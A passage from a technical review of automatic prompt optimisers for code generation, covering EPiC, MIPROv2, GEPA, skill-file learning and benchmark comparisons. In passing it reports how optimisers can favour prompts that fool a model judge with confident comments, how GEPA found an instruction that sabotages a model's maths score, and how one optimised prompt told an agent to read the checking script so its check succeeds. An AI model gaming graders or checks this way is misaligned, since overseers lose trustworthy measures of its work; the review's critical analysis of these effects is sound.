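4. Otherwise EPiC picks versions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, and changes some of their words to synonyms, so that a function "accepts" a list where it used to "take" one. One version goes into the next round unchanged.
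5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a program passes, the scores stop improving or EPiC reaches its limit on rounds.

In the four-part scheme, EPiC's space is the set of possible wordings of a single task's description, and after the first round its proposer mostly replaces words with synonyms. EPiC finds the synonyms with word lists and word vectors on the developer's own computer, which reduces the number of calls to the model.

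The metric depends on tests the model wrote itself, so EPiC has the same limits as self-reflection with such tests. It can catch the missing `max`, but not a wrong guess about touching intervals, and that guess would also affect the longer descriptions.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, the results were:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Reflexion | EPiC | Tokens, zero-shot | Tokens, Reflexion | Tokens, EPiC |
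|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88% | 92% | 95% | 167,000 | 422,000 | 407,000 |
| MBPP+ | 68% | 72% | 74% | 298,000 | 970,000 | 1,003,000 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 37% | 42% | 202,000 | 1,023,000 | 1,666,000 |

EPiC scored 1.8 to 9.7 points above zero-shot prompting with all three models in the study, but it used 2.2 to 8 times as many tokens. Prochemy searches for a prompt once, and that prompt then leads to a somewhat longer answer on each task, whereas EPiC runs a new search every time the first program fails its tests.

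It is harder to tell whether better wording produces EPiC's gains. When Taherkhani and colleagues replaced its random synonym swaps with rewrites by a model, the score on BigCodeBench-Hard was 41% instead of 42%, at higher cost. This suggests that the wording matters less than having several attempts and a way to choose among them. EPiC generates code at temperature 0, so the same prompt would give nearly the same program each time. The synonyms may provide the variation that other methods get from random token sampling. The baselines were a single zero-shot attempt and three agents, Reflexion, LATS and LDB. None of them generates several programs from the original description and keeps whichever passes the tests, which is the comparison needed to tell whether rewording the prompt helps.

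Generating eight candidates per round instead of five did not help either, and the score fell to 37%. The drop could be noise, but when the tests are unreliable, more candidates also mean more chances for a wrong program to pass.

### A case study on pandas code

Prochemy and EPiC used benchmarks with tests. Many real tasks have no tests, and Lemos and colleagues give an example of optimisation in that setting. They tried to improve the code an agent wrote for pandas, Python's main library for working with tables. Each task was a question about a table, with the column names and a few sample values. They used 60 tasks for training, 140 for validation and 50 for the final score, and ran each of the 50 twice.

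The starting instruction asked only for an answer in pandas code. MIPROv2 and InferRules each looked for a better one, and MIPROv2 ran without examples. The researchers then took the optimised instructions out of DSPy and put them into their existing agent:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting instruction | 87.5% |
| MIPROv2's instruction, as a plain system message | 90% |
| MIPROv2's instruction, in a copy of DSPy's own template | 83% |
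| InferRules | 87% |

The gain of 2.5 points is equivalent to one and a quarter tasks out of 50. If each task were a simple pass or fail, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875 \times 0.125}{50} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} \approx 0.063,$$

or 6.3 points, two and a half times the gain. Even if the second run of each task counted as 50 new tasks, it would still be 4.5 points. Establishing a difference of 2.5 points this way would take roughly 1,300 tasks. The true error is somewhat smaller, because both prompts faced the same tasks and the scoring seems to have allowed partial credit. Lemos and colleagues give no scores for individual tasks, though, so nobody can redo the comparison task by task.

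The drop from 90% to 83% is almost three times as large as the gain, even though the instruction was identical. It is only about one standard error, so it might be chance. If it is real, the template around the instruction matters more than the optimised wording. DSPy's developers told Lemos and colleagues that instructions may lose quality outside DSPy because they depend on how DSPy builds its calls to the model. That explanation would lead us to expect the imitation of DSPy's template to do better than the plain message, but here it did worse.

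### When a model scores the code

The pandas scores have another problem, which more tasks would not fix. Lemos and colleagues optimised against a language-model judge that graded each program, but they do not state what produced the final scores. It was presumably the same judge, since 100 pass-or-fail results can't average 87.5%.

Their first judge compared each program with the correct solution and gave zero to correct programs that looked slightly different from it. Optimising for this metric would push the model to copy the style of the reference code. The researchers removed the solution and had the judge imitate a panel of experts, who graded whether the code would run, how efficient it was, whether it answered the question, and whether it came without needless explanation. The final score was a weighted sum of these grades.

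This metric can rise even if no more programs are correct. If MIPROv2's instruction led to shorter explanations, the format grade would go up, and that alone could account for 2.5 points. The judge also decides whether the code answers the question by reading it, and the Self-Debug experiments showed that reading code is a poor substitute for running it.

An optimiser makes these errors worse, because it searches for prompts that score well and can't distinguish a better program from a more convincing one. Suppose the model writes a correct program 60% of the time, and the judge rejects 10% of correct programs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The judge then passes

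$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 62\%$$

of the programs. Now take two new prompts. The first raises the share of correct programs from 60% to 64%, and the judge's score goes up to 64.8%. The second solves nothing new, but leads the model to add confident comments, and the judge now accepts 30% of wrong programs. Its score is 66%. The optimiser returns the second prompt.

The judge's errors also affect the examples. Of every 62 programs it accepts, 8 are wrong. If BootstrapFewShot picked four traces with this judge as its metric, the chance that at least one was a wrong program would be about 42%. DSPy warns that an unreliable metric corrupts all the methods in this family, and advises making the metric deterministic wherever possible.

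Even a metric without errors can point the search in the wrong direction. In another experiment, Lemos and colleagues had GPT-4o mini detect faulty pandas code and used random search to find examples for the prompt. Optimising for recall, the share of faulty programs that the model caught, raised accuracy from 64.0% to 70.0%, while optimising for agreement with the correct label raised it to 82.0%. Recall could not improve because the starting prompt already caught every faulty program, though only by also flagging many good ones.

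For pandas code, a developer could compare outputs instead of using the judge. The dataset includes a correct solution for every question, so the developer could run the generated program and the solution on the same small table and check whether the results match. This test would accept correct code in any style, and confident commentary would not affect the outcome.

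## GEPA: rewriting prompts from the record of failures

MIPROv2 and Prochemy choose between prompts by their scores, and a score discards most of what happened in a run. When a faulty `merge` fails its test, the metric returns 0, while the test report contains a line like this:

```
merge([[1, 3], [3, 5]]) returned [[1, 3], [3, 5]], expected [[1, 5]]
```

The record of a failure can show what to add to a prompt. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is an optimiser that gives such records to a language model and has it rewrite the instruction. A self-reflection loop uses them to repair one program, whereas GEPA repairs the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced the method in *GEPA*, which appeared in July 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

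### One round of the loop

GEPA starts with a single prompt and a budget of rollouts, each of which is one run of the model on one task, together with its score. It splits the sample tasks into a feedback set, whose failures the rewriting model reads, and a selection set, which supplies only scores. After scoring the starting prompt on the selection set, it repeats six steps until the budget runs out:

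1. GEPA picks one prompt from the pool of prompts it has kept so far.
2. The model attempts a small batch of feedback tasks with that prompt, usually two or three.
3. GEPA collects the record of each run: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and output, the score, and any textual feedback, such as compiler errors or failed tests.
4. A second model, often a stronger one, reads the record, works out which parts of the prompt led to the failures, and writes a new version.
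5. The first model attempts the same batch with the new prompt. GEPA discards the new prompt unless the average score goes up.
6. GEPA scores a surviving prompt on the selection set and adds it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. If a system uses several prompts, say one for a planner and one for a coder, GEPA rewrites them in turn. An optional step called Merge can combine the planner prompt from one line of descent with the coder prompt from another.

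The developer has to supply a function that returns feedback along with the score. For tasks like `merge`, it could be as short as this:

```python
def evaluate(instruction, task):
    code = ask_model(instruction, task.description)
    report = run_tests(code, task.tests)
    return report.share_passed, {"Code": code, "Failures": report.messages}
```

From the failure above, the second model might write the rule "Treat ranges that share an endpoint as overlapping." This rule supplies the missing 0.97 bits for `merge` and for every later task that follows the same convention. The model could also write "In `merge`, compare with `<=`", which raises the score on the batch just as much but doesn't help with any other task. Both rules get the same result in step 5. Their scores can differ only on the selection set, and only if it contains other tasks that follow the convention.

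Step 5 is meant to save money. With 100 selection tasks, a rewrite that fails on the batch uses six rollouts (three for the old prompt and three for the new one), while a rewrite that passes uses 106. But the batch is a weak test of quality. If the model solves each task half the time with either prompt, a useless rewrite beats the old prompt on a batch of three about 34% of the time.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) also point out in *AdaGEPA* that a rewrite that passes on the batch may not beat the old prompt on the full selection set. When they chose the batch by the old prompt's largest and most frequent failures, the early prompts improved, but the final best prompt was not consistently better, perhaps because a rewrite that fixes three hard cases can break easy ones. Their own method swaps at most one task in each batch for one that targets a known weakness, and it raised the average selection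 score on six benchmarks.

### Which prompt to rewrite next

The obvious choice in step 1 is the prompt with the highest average so far. GEPA instead looks at the selection tasks one at a time. Take three prompts and three tasks:

| Task | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Best on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | A and B |
| 2 | pass | fail | fail | A |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | C |

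GEPA first lists the best prompts for each task, as in the last column. It then removes every prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates B, so B drops out. Nothing dominates C, because only C solves task 3. The prompts that remain form what economists call a Pareto frontier. GEPA draws one of them at random, with a chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it is among the best:

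$$P(A) = \frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad P(C) = \frac{1}{2+1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A averages 67%, and B and C average 33% each, so a search that always developed the prompt with the best average would start from A every time and lose whatever C contains. If task 3 is the one with touching intervals, C may be the only prompt with the right convention. GEPA will sometimes start from C and add instructions for tasks 1 and 2 based on the failures there.

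Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks and kept the rest of the method fixed. Drawing from the frontier raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping a pool of the best four raised it by 5.1. On one benchmark, always rewriting the best prompt produced a final prompt that scored 6.5 points below the starting one.

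A prompt can also reach the frontier by luck, since one lucky pass on a hard task is enough. Prochemy's weights have the same weakness, but there a lucky variant can take over the whole next round. In GEPA, a lucky prompt gets only a small share of the draws, and the prompt GEPA finally returns must have the highest average score.

### Large gains, but not on code

The main experiments compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and other optimisers on six benchmarks. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 mini on held-out tasks, in percent. GEPA, unlike MIPROv2, changed only the instructions:

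| Benchmark | What the model does | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers questions that need several documents | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | Follows precise instructions | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | Finds the evidence for a claim | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | Gets help from another model without leaking private data | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | Solves competition maths problems | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
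| LiveBench-Math | Solves maths problems | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA gained 12.2 points on average and MIPROv2 gained 5.6. HotpotQA accounts for much of both gains, but without it GEPA still gains 8.4 points on average and MIPROv2 gains 2.8. The ten-point gain on AIME-2025 represents only three more problems solved, because the set has 30.

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 9.6 points and MIPROv2 gained 2.6. Fine-tuning the same model with reinforcement learning gained 3.7 points using 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, although it beat GEPA by six points on AIME-2025. GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, mostly to score prompts rather than to collect failures.

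The winning prompts consist mostly of explicit rules. For example, the one for HotpotQA tells the model to search for the missing document and not to paraphrase the original question. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include worked examples. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, raising its average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 did when it optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 mini directly.

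None of the six benchmarks tests code generation, so the comparison with MIPROv2 may not hold for programs. Faisal and colleagues found that GEPA's long prompts mostly did worse than short advice on LiveCodeBench.

GEPA can also search for prompts that lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues used it to look for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model, fail at AIME-2025 without contradicting the task. The instruction it found mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the directions for formatting the answer. The score dropped from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal words "final answer" instead of a number.

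### Kernels: solving the tasks in the training set

Agrawal and colleagues also ran two smaller code experiments, both with GPT-4o, on kernels, which are short routines that run on an accelerator chip and must closely suit its hardware. One set of kernels targeted a recent AMD chip for AI work, and the other targeted Nvidia graphics chips, which developers program in a language called CUDA.

In these experiments, the researchers instead put the tasks they wanted to solve into both the feedback set and the selection set, so GEPA optimised on the same tasks that produced the final score. That is fine if the goal is a fast kernel for each task rather than a prompt for future tasks. But the results then measure how well GEPA searches, as EPiC's do, and can't show how well its prompts would work on new kernels.

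For the AMD chip, the measure was vector utilisation, roughly the share of the chip's parallel arithmetic hardware that the kernel keeps busy. The agent could refine each kernel up to ten times using compiler errors and profiling results:

| Method | Mean vector utilisation |
|---|---|
| Repeated refinement | 4.25% |
| The same, with passages retrieved from technical manuals | 16.33% |
| The same, with manuals and MIPROv2 | 19.03% |
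| Repeated refinement with one prompt from GEPA | 26.85% |
| Repeated refinement with GEPA's full search | 30.52% |

A single prompt achieved most of the gain, and the agent using it didn't look anything up in the manuals. The manuals still helped shape the prompt. When a kernel failed to compile, the feedback function included the matching manual passages in its feedback, so the rewriting model could copy what mattered into the prompt. GEPA's search also tried far more kernels per task than the ten refinements in the first row. The researchers reused stored outputs so that repeating a prompt could not produce a new kernel by chance, but each new prompt still gave the model another try.

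On 35 CUDA tasks, the share of kernels that ran faster than the standard PyTorch version rose from almost zero to just over 20%, or about eight tasks. Agrawal and colleagues call these "early results".

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) extended GEPA from prompts to any text that a program can score, including program code. Its CUDA kernel test still optimised the prompt, but used GPT-5 and a larger set of 31 tasks. It again scored the prompt on the same tasks used to optimise it. Of the kernels, 87% matched or beat PyTorch, 48% were at least 10% faster, and 25% were at least 20% faster. The search cost about $4.51 per kernel. The baseline was PyTorch, not GPT-5 with a plain prompt, so the figures don't separate the optimiser's contribution from the model's.

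The paper's more useful experiment removed the textual feedback and left only the score. With each kernel optimised separately, 10 of 31 ran at least 10% faster than PyTorch with feedback and 4 of 31 without it. When GEPA worked on several kernels together, the shares were 40% with feedback and 0% without. The feedback contained compiler errors with line numbers, the expected and actual outputs of failed tests, passages from the CUDA documentation, and the measured speed. The model may not have known some of this already, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from diagnosing errors and how much from reading the documentation.

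The paper also reports average speedups of 4.11 times with feedback and 1.15 times without, but the counts are a safer guide because a few kernels must dominate the first average. If 21 of the 31 kernels were less than 10% faster than PyTorch, the other ten would have to average more than ten times its speed.

When GEPA optimised related tasks together, it could apply what it learned on one to the others. On 20 randomly chosen kernels, 90% matched PyTorch when GEPA optimised them together and 50% when it optimised each one separately with the same budget per task. The share that ran at least 20% faster was 15% either way. The advantage shrinks at higher speedups in Agrawal and colleagues' tables, although they describe it as growing. Sharing did harm on unrelated problems. GEPA's packing of 26 circles into a square was slightly worse when it worked on ten other circle-packing problems at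 the same time.

### Skill files for a repository

Developers usually write a coding agent's skill files, its instructions for a repository, by hand. In February 2026, GEPA's developers released gskill, which writes them automatically, and described it in *Automatically Learning Skills for Coding Agents*. The program needs many tasks with tests from the same repository. Few projects have these in a convenient form, so the tool SWE-smith generates about 300. GEPA then runs an agent on the tasks, and a stronger model rewrites the skill file based on the agent's successes and failures.

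The first test used GPT-5 mini in a simple agent on two open-source projects, the Python template library Jinja and the Go search library Bleve. On about 60 tasks per project, the skill file raised the agent's success rate from 55% to 82% for Jinja and from 24% to 93% for Bleve. The Bleve gain is about 40 tasks, far more than chance could produce. Unlike the kernel experiments, this test scored the file on tasks that GEPA had not used.

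The developers then gave the same files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without optimising them again:

| Project | Model | Solved without the file | Solved with it | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleve | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.3% | 98.3% | 173 s | 142 s |
| Bleve | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 100% | 285 s | 169 s |
| Jinja | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.9% | 100% | 177 s | 148 s |
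| Jinja | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98.5% | 254 s | 225 s |

Only the first row shows a clear gain in solved tasks, about 11 out of 58. Claude Code already solved nearly everything in the other three, so the file mainly saved time. The figures vary a little between accounts. Tan, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in a conference abstract also titled *Automatically Learning Skills for Coding Agents*, give Haiku 100% on Bleve and 98.5% on Jinja, each one task away from the table's figure. The *optimize_anything* paper reports that the files cut the time on Bleve by 47%, but the times in the table give cuts of 18% for Haiku and 41% for Sonnet.

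The published excerpt from the Bleve file seems like sensible advice for any Go project. The advice is to run the tests early, narrow down to one package and then one test, follow the top stack-trace frame in the project's own code, and change one behaviour at a time. One command starts with `cd /testbed`, which looks like the test environment's code directory rather than one a developer would have.

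As that detail suggests, GEPA's developers acknowledge that some of the skills suit SWE-smith's fairly simple repair tasks better than everyday programming. The held-out tasks also came from SWE-smith, so the experiment doesn't show how much the file would help with a new feature or a real bug report. A run costs about $50, according to *optimize_anything*, so a team could test this on its own repository. All the results so far come from the group that develops GEPA.

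### When only the missing formula helps

Mechanical engineers at Boston University tested GEPA independently on *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Hamdi and colleagues, 2026), their set of 33 programming tasks about the finite element method, a standard way of simulating how structures bend and break. To find out whether their prompts were limiting the models' performance, they used GEPA to optimise a system prompt on 30 tasks and tested it on the other three.

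The three held-out tasks were versions of one problem: finding the load at which a frame buckles. The first version supplies helper functions, the second supplies only the function for the hardest component, the geometric stiffness matrix, and the third supplies nothing. The table gives the number of correct programs out of five attempts:

| Model | GEPA's budget | Helpers supplied | Only the matrix supplied | Nothing supplied |
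|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no optimised prompt | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | light | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | medium | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | heavy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | no optimised prompt | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | light | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | medium | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | heavy | 5 | 3 | 5 |

With the smaller budgets, GEPA gave Gemini 3 Pro the prompt "Solve the problem and provide the answer in the correct format," which made no difference on the hardest version. Both heavy-budget prompts are pages long and list every coefficient of the stiffness matrix. With the matrix in the prompt, both models went from never solving the hardest version to always solving it.

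The matrix came from a training task that asked for exactly that matrix, and the model that rewrote the prompt could read the reference solution. GEPA thus identified a fact the models lacked and added it to the prompt, which is useful when nobody knows what is missing. A developer who already knew that the models got this matrix wrong could have pasted it in without running GEPA. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues conclude that general instructions did not help and that only substantial domain knowledge did. They doubt that the prompt would help outside this narrow area of structural engineering. The evidence is limited to three versions of one problem, with five attempts at each, but a change from 0 to 5 with both models is unlikely to be luck.

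### When the lessons are about old tasks

A prompt full of specific facts works if later tasks need the same facts. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested what happens when later tasks need different ones, comparing GEPA with RELAI-VCL and Meta Harness. All three researchers work at RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL. That optimiser rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Meta Harness has a coding agent edit the code around the model.

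The tasks were hard ones from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the agent ran on GPT-5.5. Each optimiser got 200 rollouts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added ten new tasks and scored the agent on all 22, before and after a second round of 200 rollouts. The agent attempted each task twice, so the percentages in the paper convert to these counts of successful attempts:

| Agent | First 12 tasks (24 attempts) | All 22 tasks (44 attempts) | All 22, after the second round |
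|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 34 |

After the first round, GEPA's agent did better than the starting agent on the old tasks. With the new tasks included, it did slightly worse, at 54.5% against 56.8%. That difference is one attempt out of 44, so it shows that the gain disappeared but not that GEPA did harm. On the ten new tasks alone, the counts work out to 7 successes in 20 attempts for GEPA and 10 for the starting agent, a difference that could still be due to chance. Meta Harness had 14 successes and RELAI-VCL, the paper's own method, had 13, so RELAI-VCL was not the best on unseen tasks, though it led in every column of the table.

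The text of the prompt is better evidence of overfitting than the scores. It grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and to 195 after the second. Much of the new text is lessons listed under individual task names, with exact file paths and error messages. For a task about setting up a web server, the prompt tells the agent to read the script that checks the result and specifies where to put `hello.html` so that the check succeeds. Like "In `merge`, compare with `<=`", this advice raises the score on a task already used in the optimisation and takes up space in the prompt for all the others.

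Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against breaking solved tasks, but say the experiment can't rule out other explanations. RELAI-VCL could change the agent's code and tools as well as its prompt, while GEPA changed only the prompt. A version of GEPA that could edit code failed to produce a working agent. GEPA also had only 12 loosely related tasks to learn from. In the gskill experiments, it had about 200 from one repository, where a lesson from one task often applies to the next.

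### One reading of all the runs

GEPA gives its rewriting model two or three runs at a time. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft instead gave a coding agent all the stored runs at once and had it write the prompt in a single pass, a method they call Coding-Agent Skill Distillation. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, got a folder of runs and a short request to analyse them and write a skill file. It received no method to follow and could not rerun the tasks.

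The runs came from GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, on four agent benchmarks. GEPA worked with the same tasks, first without and then with a separate set of selection tasks. The scores are percentages of held-out tasks:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | One pass | GEPA, same data | GEPA, extra selection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | not run |
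| Customer service, retail | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 46.7 |
| Customer service, telecom | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 |

With the same data, the single pass beat GEPA on three of the four benchmarks, though its lead on retail was only one attempt in 120. Most of its lead in the average came from telecom. Over all four benchmarks, the single pass gained an average of 16.6 points and GEPA 10.9, but without telecom the gains were 15.4 and 15.1. GEPA won on spreadsheets, the benchmark closest to programming, both with the same data and with the extra selection tasks. With the extra tasks, it also won on retail.

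The single pass cost about $1.60 per prompt, or $6.40 for all four benchmarks. GEPA cost $8.40 in total but was cheaper on two of them. The single-pass price excludes the stored runs, which a team using an agent daily would already have. GEPA had a budget of only 120 rollouts, compared with at least 1,839 in its original experiments. When Singh and colleagues doubled the budget on telecom, however, GEPA returned the same prompt.

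Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the agent analyzed the runs. Across 24 logged sessions, it averaged 34 tool calls per session, and it typically wrote code to count things across all the runs before reading the suspicious ones. In one case it found that 123 of 284 calls to a lookup tool were exact duplicates. In another, it found that 16 of 50 runs had invented an argument for an identity check. The researchers argue that a small batch can't reliably reveal an error this common, but a batch of three would include at least one such run about 69% of the time. A batch can't show how often an error occurs, or that something never happens. For example, some telecom customers had lost service because of an unpaid bill, but none of the stored runs contained a payment, and only the single-pass prompt included a rule about it.

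The rules also replaced some of the model's own reasoning. With the skill file and no reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini scored higher on the household and retail tasks than it did with reasoning, while using well under half as many output tokens. On the telecom and spreadsheet tasks, it recovered 78% and 55% of the gain from reasoning. On a coding project, the stored runs would be an agent's past sessions, which must include failures for the method to learn from.

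## Comparing the methods on equal terms

Once a program can tune prompts automatically, the prompting methods stop being rivals and become settings. In DSPy they fit together like this:

| Method | Its place in DSPy | What a search can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | The `Predict` module without examples | The wording of the instruction |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The `ChainOfThought` module | Whether the program uses it |
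| Few-shot examples | A part of the prompt that optimisers fill | How many examples and which ones, including none |
| Reflection on failures | GEPA's way of writing new instructions | The instruction that comes out |
| Repair loops | Extra model calls that the developer programs | The number of rounds |

Two modules, ten instructions and ten sets of examples give 200 possible settings for tasks like `merge`. It is more useful to ask which setting scores highest on a given metric, and how much effort it takes to find, than whether chain-of-thought beats few-shot examples. The best setting may well combine methods, such as direct code with two examples and a rule about shared endpoints.

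Search probably also makes comparisons fairer. Researchers often refine a new method for weeks and compare it with a baseline prompt that took minutes, so the gap between them partly reflects the difference in effort. Huang and colleagues found, for example, that a clearer first prompt beat Self-Refine's whole revision loop. If an optimiser tunes every method with the same budget, the difference in effort disappears. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that results from unoptimised prompts can be misleading.

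The argument holds only if the methods are tuned equally, the metric measures what the developer wants, and the best settings are also best on new tasks and models.

Methods are hard to tune equally because they use such different resources. *Optimization before Evaluation* tuned instructions alone with TextGrad, using at most 15 training examples per pass, but tuned instructions and prompt examples together with MIPRO, using up to 200 training and 300 validation samples. A difference between the two methods' results could come from the prompt examples, the optimiser or the amount of data. Other researchers give each method the same number of rollouts, but this leaves out the calls that rewrite the prompt and counts a 700-token rollout the same as a 7,000-token one.

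Trying more settings also makes it more likely that one scores well by luck. If an optimiser scores 200 equally good settings on 50 tasks each, the winner will look about 19 points better than it is, compared with 12 points for the best of 16 prompts in the earlier example. With scores this noisy, a search can do worse than zero-shot prompting even when using no examples is one of its options, and only held-out tasks will reveal this.

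Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested prompting methods with GPT-4o mini on six datasets, none of which involved code. Every method except zero-shot prompting had the same pools of 100, 200 or 300 examples, and all were tested on the same 200 questions per dataset. Zero-shot prompting averaged 74.5%, fixed examples up to 77.8%, five retrieved examples up to 78.3%, and an automatic prompt optimiser no more than 74.3%. The best setting never beat the runner-up by a statistically significant margin, though on some datasets the runner-up was the same method with a different number of examples. The optimiser ran for only three rounds and used GPT-4o mini to revise its prompts, so this was not a strong test of prompt search, even with equal data.

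### Fourteen techniques without a search

Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, compared 14 techniques on ten software engineering tasks with four models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o3-mini. They wrote ten versions of each technique's prompt and spread the tasks evenly across them. This keeps one lucky wording from deciding the result, but it measures a technique's average performance across wordings, whereas an optimiser searches for the best wording.

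The code generation comparison used 391 tasks from CONCODE, the Java dataset. Universal self-consistency, in which the model writes several answers and then picks the most consistent one, had the highest average score across the models, at 24.44, against 23.18 for a plain prompt. Tree of thought, which has the model explore several branches of reasoning, averaged 13.45. Universal self-consistency scored highest with three of the four models, while DeepSeek-V3 did best with examples it made up itself.

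These are CodeBLEU scores, which measure how similar a program is to a reference solution in wording, syntax and data flow, without running the code. A `merge` function with `<` in place of `<=` differs from the reference by one token and would score close to 100, while a correct function with a differently built loop would score much lower. The ranking therefore shows which technique produces code that looks most like CONCODE's reference solutions, and self-consistency's lead of 1.3 points may have little to do with correctness.

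Retrieved examples also raised scores on two other tasks, from 25.2 to 65.4 for writing test assertions and from 30.2 to 42.1 for translating code. Both tasks have a fixed form that an example can show. Tree of thought scored 0.9 on assertions, probably also because of format. If a response lacked the required markers around the answer, Santana Junior and colleagues scored the entire response, so any reasoning around the code would have lowered its score.

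The winners also depended on the model. Across all the tasks, the three open-weight models mostly agreed on the best technique, usually retrieved examples. o3-mini most often did best when the prompt simply gave it a role, such as a code reviewer. On code generation, retrieved examples were its worst technique, while tree of thought was the worst for the other three. (The paper's own tables disagree on which of the two was worst overall.)

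Santana Junior and colleagues also divided each score by the tokens and the time used. For code generation, the plain prompt had the best score per token, retrieved examples had the best score per second, and Self-Refine came last on both. A ratio like this is nearly always highest for the method that uses the fewest resources. Self-consistency scored 5% higher than the plain prompt, so to match its score per token it could use at most 5% more tokens, which is impossible for a method that writes several answers.

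### Six strategies and their energy use

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) ran the generated code in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*. They built six strategies in DSPy, without its optimisers, and tested them on HumanEval+ and 150 tasks from MBPP+, using open-weight models of up to 34 billion parameters. Their version of self-consistency generates five chain-of-thought answers and takes a vote. Program-of-thought adds a syntax check, least-to-most splits the task into smaller problems and solves them in order, and ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool.

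The table averages eight models and both benchmarks. The last column is the energy per task divided by the pass rate:

| Strategy | Pass@1 (%) | Tokens per task | Energy per task (Wh) | Energy per solved task (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 61.8 | 878 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Chain-of-thought | 63.9 | 707 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Program-of-thought | 59.3 | 1,858 | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| ReAct | 59.6 | 5,889 | 1.40 | 2.35 |
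| Least-to-most | 57.9 | 5,006 | 1.68 | 2.90 |
| Self-consistency | 65.8 | 3,530 | 1.81 | 2.75 |

Chain-of-thought seems to offer the best balance between working programs and energy use. Out of 2,512 programs, it produced about 52 more working ones than the direct prompt and used 8% more energy. Self-consistency produced slightly more working programs than chain-of-thought, but each additional one took about 80 Wh, roughly 140 times the average for a chain-of-thought solution.

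ReAct's poor result is weak evidence about repair loops in general. Its only tool was a syntax checker, so the model got no feedback on whether its code gave the right output. This is closer to having the model reread its code, which is a weak method, than to running trusted tests.

Oddly, the direct prompt used more tokens than chain-of-thought. Al Mamun and Uddin attribute this to models that tend to reason. DSPy's direct module has no separate place for reasoning and no limit on the answer, so these models seem to put their reasoning into the answer field. Direct prompting in DSPy is therefore not quite the same baseline as sending the bare task to the model. Al Mamun and Uddin also dropped two of the smallest models, which couldn't follow DSPy's format reliably, and a third that used far more tokens than the rest. One of the two small models, StarCoder2-3B, answered a HumanEval+ task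 with a row of zeros.

Token counts predicted energy use only moderately well, and running time predicted it much better. Carbon emissions depended more on location than on either. The same chain-of-thought workload used about twice as much energy on a machine in Ontario as on one in Alberta but emitted 78% less carbon, because Ontario's electricity is mostly nuclear and hydroelectric.

### More than 2,000 combinations

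Neither of these comparisons tuned anything, but *LangProBe* (Tan, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did so across more than 2,000 combinations of task, program, optimiser and model. The programs ranged from a single direct call to pipelines in which the model writes several answers, criticises them, and then ranks or merges them. The study used six models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and o1-mini.

MIPROv2 did best overall when a stronger model wrote its proposals, and a random search over self-generated examples did nearly as well. On the Llama models, the median relative gain was between 6.3% and 18.1%, depending on the optimiser, and the top tenth of results had relative gains of over 80%. Some optimised programs did worse than the originals. This happened most often with InferRules, DSPy's rule-writing optimiser, because rules that fitted the validation tasks failed on the test tasks.

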